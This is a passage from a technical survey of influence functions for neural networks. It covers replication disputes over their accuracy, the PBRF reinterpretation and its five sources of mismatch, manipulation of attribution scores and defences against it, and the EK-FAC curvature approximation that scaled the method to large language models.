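The choice of test image adds more uncertainty, as the range of 0.92 to 0.38 within a single network shows. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters during training, also adds uncertainty. When Basu and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST with four different optimisers, the Spearman correlation was 0.56, plus or minus 0.11. In one check with more test images, they computed the correlation over eight images from different parts of the loss range. The small CNN scored 0.78 on MNIST, while in a similar test the 18-layer ResNet scored 0.11 on CIFAR-100. These results support the broad contrast between small and large networks, but the table isn't enough to rank architectures more finely or to establish at what depth the estimates stop being useful.

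The results for weight decay are also less uniform than the Iris experiment suggests. Three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it on the highest-loss image. VGG13 went from 0.63 to 0.73, a 14-layer VGG network from 0.59 to 0.64, and the 18-layer ResNet from 0.42 to 0.69. LeNet and ResNet-50 did much worse without it. Basu and colleagues limit their claim to certain architectures and datasets, which these results support, but they can't predict which ones. They used a weight decay of 0.001 for every architecture and accept that each may need a different setting. If so, part of the apparent effect of depth may come from a setting that suited the smaller networks better.

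These experiments also do not show how much of the error comes from LiSSA. Its contribution was small on Iris, but that network was tiny and had an exact answer to compare against, which the deeper image networks lacked. A low correlation for ResNet-50 could mean that the influence formula is wrong, that LiSSA computed it badly, or that the retraining runs did not measure the effect of removal. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* later split the mismatch into five parts to measure them separately.

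The ImageNet experiment shows how serious the problem with retraining can be. Basu and colleagues noticed that their retraining results varied a great deal and suspected that the original model had not fully converged. To check, they trained it for two more passes on the full training set. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The fall must have been for the fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the gila monster's loss started at only 0.081. The fox's loss therefore fell by about a quarter, and the gila monster's nearly doubled.

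An image's influence score would have to be about 800,000 for its removal from a set of 1.2 million to have a predicted effect of 0.679. Drift on this scale would be harmless if it were identical in every retraining run, since a correlation ignores a constant shift. But the runs take different paths, and a difference between them of even a small fraction of the drift could hide the effect of one image. Both good and bad estimates would correlate poorly with results like these, so the ImageNet figures are weak evidence against influence functions, although people often cite them as the most damaging. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining was a noisy standard on ImageNet, and suggest removing groups of images, whose combined effect should be easier to detect.

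### A rerun that blamed the tests

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the fault might lie mostly in how researchers check the estimates. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network size, with and without weight decay. They also tried two methods meant to make training less sensitive to its random start: averaging the parameters over many training steps, and using a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. Neither depth nor width had a statistically significant effect on the correlation, even though the largest eigenvalue grew with network size, as in the original experiments. This counts against curvature as the cause. Epifano and colleagues attributed the original trend to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

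In this apparent failure to replicate, Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer after each removal, whereas Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian of the small network. Retraining only the last layer is a convex problem however many layers lie underneath, as in Koh and Liang's demonstrations with Inception. Theory therefore gives little reason to expect depth to matter in the rerun, while it could still have made the estimates worse in Basu and colleagues' experiment. The rerun is good evidence that single runs on Iris are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that depth is harmless.

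The two groups largely agree about bigger networks. Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. The correlation was significant only for the small network on MNIST and fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The Bayesian approach had given the best results on Iris but had no significant advantage in these experiments.

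They could not eliminate the low correlations, so they questioned what the correlations mean. They objected that Spearman correlation can be misleading when the true and estimated changes do not rise and fall together. They gave the example of two networks that both score about 0.85. In the Iris network, the estimates track the true changes closely once rescaled, while in the MNIST network they are far from them. The warning is fair, but it helps the critics more than the defenders, because it shows that a high Spearman correlation can hide bad estimates. To explain away the low correlations, defenders would have to show cases where good estimates score poorly.

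Epifano and colleagues' objection to the retraining procedure is more persuasive. When they followed the test loss during retraining, it settled smoothly for Iris but jumped sharply for MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model left its starting minimum. The measured change would then include the effects of that move. Basu and colleagues had compared warm starts with cold starts, found similar parameters and correlations, and concluded that the warm start was good enough. Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody had shown this for large datasets.

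They also point out that the effect of removing one training example shrinks as datasets grow. Each removal takes away a weight of $1/n$, which is about 0.0067 for Iris and 0.000017 for MNIST. On a large dataset the true effect approaches zero, but the jumps during retraining do not. Together with the drift on ImageNet, this is probably the best reason to distrust low correlations on large datasets.

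Epifano and colleagues weaken the case against influence functions, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate. They conclude that, because the checks are flawed, there is no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. By the same reasoning, there would be little evidence that the explanations are accurate in large networks, since Koh and Liang's neural network result came from the same kind of check. Epifano and colleagues also admit that they could not identify where or why the checks fail.

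### Changing the scores on purpose

Even accurate influence scores could be manipulated. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) asked whether two images that look the same to a person and get the same label from a network also get the same explanation. Most of the paper is about saliency maps, but they also tested influence functions. Following Koh and Liang, they trained only the last layer of an Inception network to tell roses from sunflowers.

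"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" showed that an imperceptible change to a test image could leave the network's prediction the same but produce a very different set of most influential training images. In one case, the most influential images for a sunflower changed from other sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label had increased. Random noise of a similar size had a much milder effect, so accidental changes are less of a worry than deliberate ones.

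This can happen because, in the influence formula, the test image affects the scores only through the gradient of its loss. A small change spread over many pixels can change the direction of that gradient without changing the predicted label. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the changes to an image that most affect the explanation generally differ from those that most affect the prediction, so someone can alter the explanation while leaving the prediction the same.

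Since only the last layer was trainable, the formula had its strongest theoretical support, and the scores for the original and the altered image could both have matched retraining closely. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about saliency maps. They argue that the method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input and that the network itself is fragile, and they deny that this makes interpretation methods broken or meaningless. This is only partly reassuring for someone who reads the top-ranked images as the reason for a prediction. If the predictions for two indistinguishable sunflower images have entirely different reasons, a list of influential images reveals less about how the network recognises sunflowers than it appears to.

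*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a manipulator who controls the model's training, rather than the query as in that experiment. Its main example is a market in which suppliers are paid according to how much their data helps a model, as measured by influence scores. The company that trains the model might want to favour one supplier. An auditor with some test examples could detect invented scores, but the company could train a slightly different model and compute its scores honestly.

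Yadav and colleagues found that this usually works for logistic regression. They could often raise a chosen training example to the top of the ranking with only a small loss of accuracy. They also showed that when developers use influence scores to weight training examples, altered scores can make the later model less fair. However, they proved that some datasets contain an example that no logistic regression model could bring into the top ranks. The proof relies on a constructed case, so it doesn't guarantee that any given dataset contains such an example.

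Their explanation is that many models can behave almost identically and still have different influential examples. They describe their work as separate from the dispute over approximation error, since they tested how the scores respond to a change in the model and did not compare them with retraining. The two problems are related, though, because the formula assumes that the model is at the minimum of its training loss, and a model altered to produce particular scores generally is not.

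Similar results soon appeared for larger models and for people with less control. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) showed that people who contribute data can inflate their share of the payments, in both image classification and text generation, without access to the other contributors' data or the model's parameters. This is partly because many attribution methods give high scores to unusual examples, as influence functions do to badly fitted ones. The problem remained open when *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reported that one participant in shared training could raise its measured contribution without lowering the model's accuracy, although the paper tested scores based on marginal contribution, not influence functions.

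### Defences against manipulation

Yadav and colleagues suggest two defences. One is for the company to provide a cryptographic proof that it trained the model as promised. The other is to check whether the model is at a minimum of its training loss. This check should work well for a strictly convex problem such as regularised logistic regression, which has only one minimum, so any altered model would fail. It is much less useful for a deep network. Honest developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, so their models would fail too, and a non-convex loss may have many minima, so a dishonest developer could choose among them.

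In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) tried to measure how stable a ranking of training examples is. They worked with TRAK, a relative of influence functions that treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. For each training example, they compute an interval meant to contain its score under any shift in the training data up to a chosen size. If the intervals for two examples do not overlap, no shift up to that size can reverse their order, and the pair counts as certified.

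With the ordinary measure of distance between data points, the intervals were too wide to certify any of the pairs. They were this wide because TRAK divides by the variance of the data in each direction. The largest variance was about 270,000 times the smallest, so a tiny shift in a low-variance direction could change the scores enormously. Li and colleagues then used a measure of distance that counts a shift in such a direction as large, and certified 68.7% of the pairs.

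This lets researchers prove more, but the scores are the same as before. The new measure excludes many of the shifts that caused the trouble, because they no longer count as small. Li and colleagues also trained only the network's last layer, which has 5,130 parameters. Their guarantee covers shifts in the training data, but not an altered query or a deliberately altered model.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a way for someone with little computing power to check scores from a company they don't trust. Retraining the model on a few random subsets of the data and measuring how well the scores predict the results can't establish that the scores are honest. If the average squared error is 0.22, the checker can't tell whether that is the best anyone could do or whether honest scores would have achieved 0.022. A company that pays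 by score could therefore halve every score, save half the money and still pass this check.

The protocol estimates the lowest error that any scores could achieve, without computing the best scores, and accepts the company's scores only if their error is close to that minimum. To reduce the checker's work, the company does part of this estimation and the checker tests its answers on a sample. The guarantee holds with high probability even if the company has unlimited computing power. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number of models the checker must train grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

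Even so, a tolerance of 0.1 could require training on the order of a hundred models, which is infeasible for a large language model. The analysis also assumes that everyone uses the same fixed random seed, which removes the noise that made the ImageNet retraining hard to interpret. The protocol judges scores by how well they predict retraining. Karchmer and colleagues note that the checker may therefore reject scores from an honest company that relies on an approximation, such as an influence function, if those scores fall too far short of the best possible ones.

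## The reply that the estimates answer a different question

Basu and colleagues treated retraining as the correct answer and counted any departure from it as an error in the influence scores. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Juhan Bae, Nathan Ng and colleagues (2022) agreed that the scores match retraining badly in neural networks, but argued that adding damping and using parameters from an unfinished training run change what the formula estimates. They named the new quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that result from changing one example's weight while penalising movement away from the trained model's outputs and parameters. They argued that influence functions usually estimate the PBRF well.

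### Five sources of mismatch

To find where the mismatch arises, Bae and colleagues started from leave-one-out retraining with a cold start and moved to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time. Each step can add to the mismatch.

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from a fresh initialisation and retraining from the learned parameters. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and has two training examples: A, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and B, with input (1, 1) and target 3. Training fits both perfectly at $\theta = (1, 2)$. If we remove B, the remaining data only require $\theta_1 = 1$, so a warm start stays at (1, 2) and still predicts 3 for B's input, while a cold start from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0) and predicts 1. B's influence score is zero because the trained model fits B perfectly, which makes B's gradient zero. The score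 therefore matches the warm-start result but not the cold-start one. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data and the starting point helps determine which one training reaches.

The other four parts appear in the earlier model that fits one number to 1, 2, 3 and 10. Suppose training stops at 5, before reaching the mean of 4, and we want the effect of removing the 3. With damping of 0.25, the steps are:

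| Calculation | Resulting θ | Part of the mismatch added |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the 3, cold start | 4.33 | – |
| Retrain without the 3, warm start | 4.33 | Warm-start gap: 0 |
| Also penalise moving away from 5 | 4.5 | Proximity gap: 0.17 |
| Also replace the training loss with a penalty on changing the outputs (the PBRF) | 5.5 | Non-convergence gap: 1 |
| Use the damped influence formula | 5.4 | Linearisation error: 0.1 |
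| Compute the formula with one step of LiSSA | 5.375 | Solver error: 0.025 |

The proximity gap comes from damping, whose penalty on moving the parameters here stops the model 0.17 short of where retraining would take it.

The non-convergence gap comes from unfinished training. Retraining without the 3 lowers $\theta$ from 5 to 4.33, but only because it also completes the training. Completing the training with the 3 still in the data would have lowered $\theta$ to 4, so removing the 3 raises the final value by 0.33. The PBRF and the influence formula both give an increase. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect, because someone asking about one example does not want to know what longer training would do.

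The linearisation error arises because the formula extends a straight line from $\epsilon = 0$. In the table, the formula leaves out the loss of a quarter of the curvature when the 3 is removed. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product only approximately. Bae and colleagues cite evidence that stopping LiSSA early also acts like extra damping.

They call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence parts gaps because each is the difference between correct solutions to two different problems. The linearisation and solver parts are errors in the usual sense, since each is the difference between an approximation and the quantity it approximates.

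### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

In their main experiments, Bae and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Parameters affect the loss in two stages: they determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. The ordinary Hessian includes curvature from both stages, while the Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters:

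$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i.$$

The matrix $J_i$ contains the first derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) describes the missing part as the curvature of the model's output, weighted by the residuals (how far the predictions are from their targets).

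For example, suppose a model outputs $\theta^2$, the target is 4 and the loss is half the squared error. At $\theta = 0.5$, the output's slope is 1, so the Gauss-Newton curvature is 1. The true curvature is −6.5, because the model fits badly and the term that Gauss-Newton leaves out is large. At $\theta = 2$ the fit is perfect and both curvatures are 16. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the outputs. Squared error meets this condition, and so does cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. The Gauss-Newton Hessian can still have directions with zero curvature, so it needs damping before inversion. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the damped version standard practice in influence-function analysis.

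### The PBRF objective

The PBRF also needs a measure of how much the outputs have changed, and Bae and colleagues used the Bregman divergence. If $y^s$ is the trained model's output on an example and $y$ is a new output, the divergence is

$$D(y, y^s) = L(y) - L(y^s) - \nabla L(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

This is the height of the loss at $y$ above the tangent line drawn at $y^s$. Suppose the target is 10, the old output is 4 and the new output is 5. Half the squared error falls from 18 to 12.5, but the tangent line at 4 falls to 12, so the divergence is 0.5. The new output incurs this penalty even though it is closer to the target, because the divergence measures departure from the old output. For squared error, the divergence is half the squared distance between the two outputs and does not depend on the target. Bae and colleagues note that for squared error and cross-entropy, using this term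 is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the original labels.

Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training stopped and $f(\theta, x_i)$ for the model's output on example $i$. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on an example $z$, the PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

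The first term penalises changes to the outputs on the training data. The second changes the weight of $z$, with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for removal, and the last penalises changes to the parameters. For removal, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes the goal as raising the loss on the removed example while staying close to the trained model in both outputs and parameters.

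When $\epsilon$ is zero, only the two penalties remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is a minimum no matter where training stopped. The interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this property and the implicit function theorem to derive the influence formula without assuming, as the classical derivation does, that training has converged.

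The derivation is short. For a small $\epsilon$, the solution moves by a small $\Delta = \theta - \theta^s$, and the objective is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top G \Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^s)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^\top\Delta,$$

plus a constant. The Gauss-Newton Hessian appears here without any further approximation. The curvature of the outputs would enter multiplied by the slope of the divergence, and that slope is zero at the old outputs. Setting the gradient to zero gives $(G + \lambda I)\Delta = -\epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta^s)$, and therefore

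$$\Delta = -\epsilon\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^s).$$

This is the influence formula with a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore treats it as the exact influence for the PBRF instead of a rough influence for retraining. But it is exact only as a rate of change at $\epsilon = 0$, so using it to estimate the effect of removing a whole example still involves a linearisation error.

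In a direction of curvature 2, damping of 0.1 changes the gradient's multiplier only slightly, from 0.5 to $1/2.1 \approx 0.48$. In a flat direction, where the undamped formula is undefined, the multiplier is $1/0.1 = 10$, and halving the damping would double it. The size of the estimated move in flat and nearly flat directions therefore depends mainly on the damping chosen.

### How large each part was

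Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on tasks ranging from logistic regression to image classification and language modelling. For each network, they removed 20 random training examples one at a time. Cold starts used the original initialisation, and the warm-start and PBRF runs lasted half as long as the original training. Each part's size is the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. The table shows some of the results. The autoencoder compresses images and reconstructs them, and the Transformer is a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text.

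| Network and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumour data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
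| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For most networks, the two errors were at least an order of magnitude smaller than the gaps. AlexNet was an exception because its proximity gap was smaller than its solver error. The Transformer was another exception, and it matters more for language models. Its linearisation error was by far the largest of any network tested, at about a sixth of its proximity gap.

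These distances may make the estimates look better than they are, because the errors in this table can be small even when the estimates of one example's effect are poor. Removing one example from thousands, with a penalty on moving the parameters, barely changes them. The PBRF and the influence estimate therefore both stay close to the trained model, and so to each other, even if the estimate has the wrong sign. The gaps involve much larger movements, because a new training run can end at quite different parameters.

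Correlations between estimated and measured changes in test loss are better evidence, because they compare the effects of different examples. Bae and colleagues reported these for five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST:

| Network | Cold start, Spearman | Warm start, Spearman | PBRF, Spearman | PBRF, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
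| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The estimates match the PBRF far better than they do retraining. The match is less impressive for LeNet, where a Pearson correlation of 0.93 and a Spearman correlation of only 0.52 suggest that a few large effects account for much of the agreement. There are no correlation figures for the Transformer, which had the largest errors. The choice of curvature matrix does not explain the results. On four smaller tasks, estimates that used the ordinary Hessian, as Basu and colleagues did, had Pearson correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 with the PBRF.

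The strongest support for the reply comes from an experiment that did not use the PBRF objective. Bae and colleagues trained each model further twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two results. This removes the effect of longer training while keeping the original loss. Across the four smaller tasks, the Pearson correlation with the estimates was between 0.05 and 0.44 for ordinary warm starts and between 0.52 and 0.92 for this difference. Much of the apparent failure on those tasks therefore came from drift during retraining, the same problem that made Basu and colleagues' ImageNet results hard to interpret.

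Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a fully connected network. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, as expected, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. Depth was not strongly related to any part, contrary to Basu and colleagues' findings. Removing more of the training data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap, so support for the PBRF reading is weaker for large groups than for single examples.

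### Whether the new target lowers the bar

Changing the target justifies part of the method, but some of the three gaps are harder to excuse than others. The non-convergence gap is the easiest to excuse, because anyone studying the effect of one example would want to exclude the effect of longer training.

The proximity gap is harder to dismiss. Researchers usually choose damping so that the matrix has an inverse or the solver converges, as Han and colleagues did for BERT, rather than to learn how a model would behave if held near its current parameters. Damping can also improve the match with the PBRF without making the scores more informative. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. With enough damping, the PBRF would barely move from the current parameters, and the formula would estimate it almost perfectly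 but reveal little about retraining.

The warm-start gap matters most to someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from. In the example with A and B, the model predicts 3 for B's input only because B was in the training data. The PBRF for removing B leaves that prediction at 3, so B gets no credit. That is the wrong answer for someone tracing a false statement to its source, even though Bae and colleagues would count it as a gap.

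Bae and colleagues reply that the usual applications don't depend on exact retraining. To show this, they gave random labels to 10% of the examples in a subset of MNIST and ranked every training example by its estimated influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and checking examples in the order given by influence functions also found them much faster than checking at random. This is good evidence that the scores are useful for cleaning data, but weak evidence that they explain predictions, because a mislabelled example tends to stand out by its high loss alone. Koh and Liang had compared their spam ranking with one based on training loss, but Bae and colleagues compared theirs only with random checking.

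The PBRF is more convincing as a benchmark for algorithms. If a new solver's scores match retraining poorly, the solver may be inaccurate, or the formula may estimate something other than the effect of retraining. Comparing the scores with the PBRF removes much of this ambiguity. A researcher can also compute the PBRF without training to convergence or adding strong weight decay to the original model.

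Bae and Roger Grosse, a co-author of the 2022 paper, soon acknowledged the limits of such a benchmark. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used the PBRF to check a faster approximation for language models. They said they had not examined how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately wanted to understand. They also expected influence functions to miss important nonlinear changes, such as the formation of complex circuits (parts of a network that work together to carry out a computation) or a global reorganisation of how a model represents information. This is a large concession, because some of the most interesting behaviour of language models may depend on such changes.

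### How long an estimate stays predictive

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) still treated real training as what the estimates should predict, and worked out how far ahead they can predict it. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and concluded that four are manageable.

The influence formula does not require a convex loss. If the Hessian is invertible, there is a unique point near the trained parameters where the reweighted loss has the same gradient that the original loss had when training stopped. The formula gives the rate at which this point moves as the weight changes, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it.

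The assumption that the Hessian is safe to invert often fails, and ordinary damping may be too weak to fix it. In Schioppa and colleagues' image network, the weight-decay setting was about 0.0001, while the most negative curvature was about −5. They recommend restricting the calculation to the directions where curvature is largest in magnitude. They also found that conjugate gradients, one of the solvers Koh and Liang used, gave scores with no predictive power on their networks, because the method requires positive curvature. Switching to a related solver without that requirement fixed the problem. When researchers use the ordinary Hessian, solver error can therefore be much more serious than it appears in Bae and colleagues' table.

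The other two manageable assumptions concern the path that training takes. The influence formula ignores the path. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, tries to include it by adding up dot products of gradients from several points during training. But it treats the steps as independent, although a change at one step affects every later one. Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term. If $\delta_t$ is the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight after $t$ steps, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then

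$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t H_t \delta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

TracIn leaves out the term $\eta_t H_t \delta_t$, which affects how earlier shifts carry forward. This term shrinks them where curvature is positive and the steps are small, and makes them grow where curvature is negative. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant curvature of −5, an existing shift would grow by half at every step and be about 58 times as large after ten steps.

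This growth undermines the fifth assumption, that the shift in the parameters stays roughly proportional to the change in the training examples' weight. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between the original and reweighted training runs that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. An upper bound could be far above the actual distance, but when they gave 16 training examples extra weight, the distance did grow exponentially in both BERT and an image network, quickly at first and then more slowly.

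They next measured how long the scores stay predictive. Starting from a partly trained model, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn and continued training with the data in the same order every time. At each step, they compared the influence scores with the actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples. For BERT on film-review sentiment, the correlation was high after a few steps and then quickly fell to around zero. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Random differences between runs cannot explain this, because the training was deterministic.

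The experiment reduced an example's weight by 0.01, which is 500 times as large a change as deleting one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The scores may therefore stop predicting the effect sooner than they would for a real deletion, although the exponential growth suggests that they would eventually fail there too.

Schioppa and colleagues concluded that retraining from scratch is the wrong test, and that researchers should compare influence scores with the results of a few more training steps. This is close to Bae and colleagues' position, since both groups treat influence as a local effect, and stopping early can have a similar effect to penalising movement, at least for simple quadratic losses. But the PBRF's penalties hold the model near its starting point, which limits the divergence that Schioppa and colleagues observed. A close match with the PBRF therefore does not show how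 many steps of real training an estimate can predict.

They also proposed using the estimates to correct a model's mistakes, for which the estimates need to hold only briefly. They found the 50 training examples that most supported a mistake, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. A second version trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the mistake, with their labels unchanged. Both versions corrected BERT's mistakes far more often than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. On CIFAR-10, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Training on opposing examples didn't work there, since only 54% of them had the label that the test image needed.

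### The PBRF as a target in 2026

By 2026, some researchers had adopted the PBRF as their standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) used it to study the removal of groups of training examples. Because influence scores are additive, a group's total may be near zero either because no member matters or because strong effects cancel out. Choi and colleagues divided each group into clusters, adjusted how much each cluster contributed, and accounted for the curvature lost when the group is removed. On logistic regression and two neural networks, this predicted the PBRF's changes in test loss better than adding the scores did. The result clearly shows that the benchmark can help improve an algorithm, but it doesn't establish that the new estimates are closer to retraining.

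*Steering by Influence* treats the penalties as an advantage. It aims to find training examples that strengthen a chosen concept in a language model without disturbing its other behaviour. An example scores highly if giving it more weight promotes the concept with little change elsewhere, which is what the PBRF measures. The local target suits this purpose because the user wants to adjust an existing model rather than learn how training produced it.

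Other researchers still use retraining as the test. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method for large models, includes a check that retrains GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, after removing each of 50 training sequences in turn. The check uses 50 random seeds and 2,550 training runs in total. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise that made earlier comparisons unreliable, and it measures the effect on a distribution of models instead of a single one. However, the training set had only 1,024 sequences, so the check is still far smaller in scale than the models it is meant to inform.

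Sindlinger and colleagues also have doubts about leave-one-out retraining, but they object to assuming that high-scoring examples are relevant. They train one language model on a collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical construction. If only the first model has learned the fact or construction, they check whether the influence scores identify the removed sentences. Scores that match the PBRF perfectly could still fail this test.

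## How curvature approximations brought the method to large language models

Explaining one output of a large language model with an influence function requires two demanding computations. The first is the inverse-Hessian-vector product for the query, which takes LiSSA thousands of steps that must be repeated for every new query. The second is a gradient for every training sequence that might have contributed to the output. Grosse and colleagues point out that computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as the pretraining itself, which meant millions of dollars for the models of 2023.

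*Scaling Up Influence Functions* had already reduced the computation needed for the inverse-Hessian-vector product by using Arnoldi iteration to find the dominant directions of curvature and working only in those. Its vision transformers had 300 million parameters. According to Grosse and colleagues, these were the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions before their own work. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, about 170 times as many.

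### Approximating the curvature of one layer

Grosse and colleagues replaced LiSSA with Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC), which other researchers had developed in 2018 to speed up training. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. EK-FAC builds its approximation from two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, which have 2 million entries in total.

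It can do this because a layer's gradient is the outer product of two vectors. The layer turns a vector of inputs $a$ into outputs $s = Wa$. If $d_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $i$, then the gradient for the weight that joins input $j$ to output $i$ is $d_i a_j$. The whole gradient is therefore $d\,a^\top$, a table of every product of one number from $d$ and one from $a$. The 2,000 numbers in these two vectors determine all million entries.

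The curvature matrix has a similar form. For the usual language-model loss, the Gauss-Newton Hessian equals the average product of pairs of gradient entries, as long as the gradients come from words sampled from the model's own predictions and not from the words in the actual text. The entry for two weights, one joining input $j$ to output $i$ and the other joining input $l$ to output $k$, is the average of $d_i d_k a_j a_l$. K-FAC, the 2015 method that EK-FAC corrects, assumes that the inputs are independent of the output slopes, so the average splits in two:

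$$\mathbb{E}[d_i d_k a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[d_i d_k]\,\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l].$$

The averages of $d_i d_k$ form one small matrix, $S$, and the averages of $a_j a_l$ form the other, $A$. Inverting the approximation requires inverting only these two matrices. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged in the same shape as $W$, the inverse-Hessian-vector product is $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$. Inverting both matrices takes on the order of $10^9$ operations, while inverting the full matrix would take about $10^{18}$.

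The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two equally common training examples. The first has input 1 and output slope 3, and the second has input 3 and output slope 1. Both gradients are 3, so the true curvature is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared slope, which are both 5, and gets 25. Dividing by 25 instead of 9 makes the estimated change in the weight almost three times too small.

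EK-FAC corrects errors of this kind. Each of the two small matrices has 1,000 eigenvectors, and pairing every eigenvector of one with every eigenvector of the other gives a million directions in the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct 9 in the one-weight example. If $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ contain the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ the million corrected eigenvalues, the damped product is

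$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^\top V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right]Q_A^\top,$$

where the division is entry by entry. The formula rotates the query's gradient into the new directions, divides each component by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back. Fitting the eigenvectors and eigenvalues is expensive, but it happens once per model. After that, a new query requires only a few matrix multiplications.

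Grosse and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of its average eigenvalue. In a direction whose curvature is a hundredth of the average, this damping makes the multiplier 11 times smaller than it would otherwise be.

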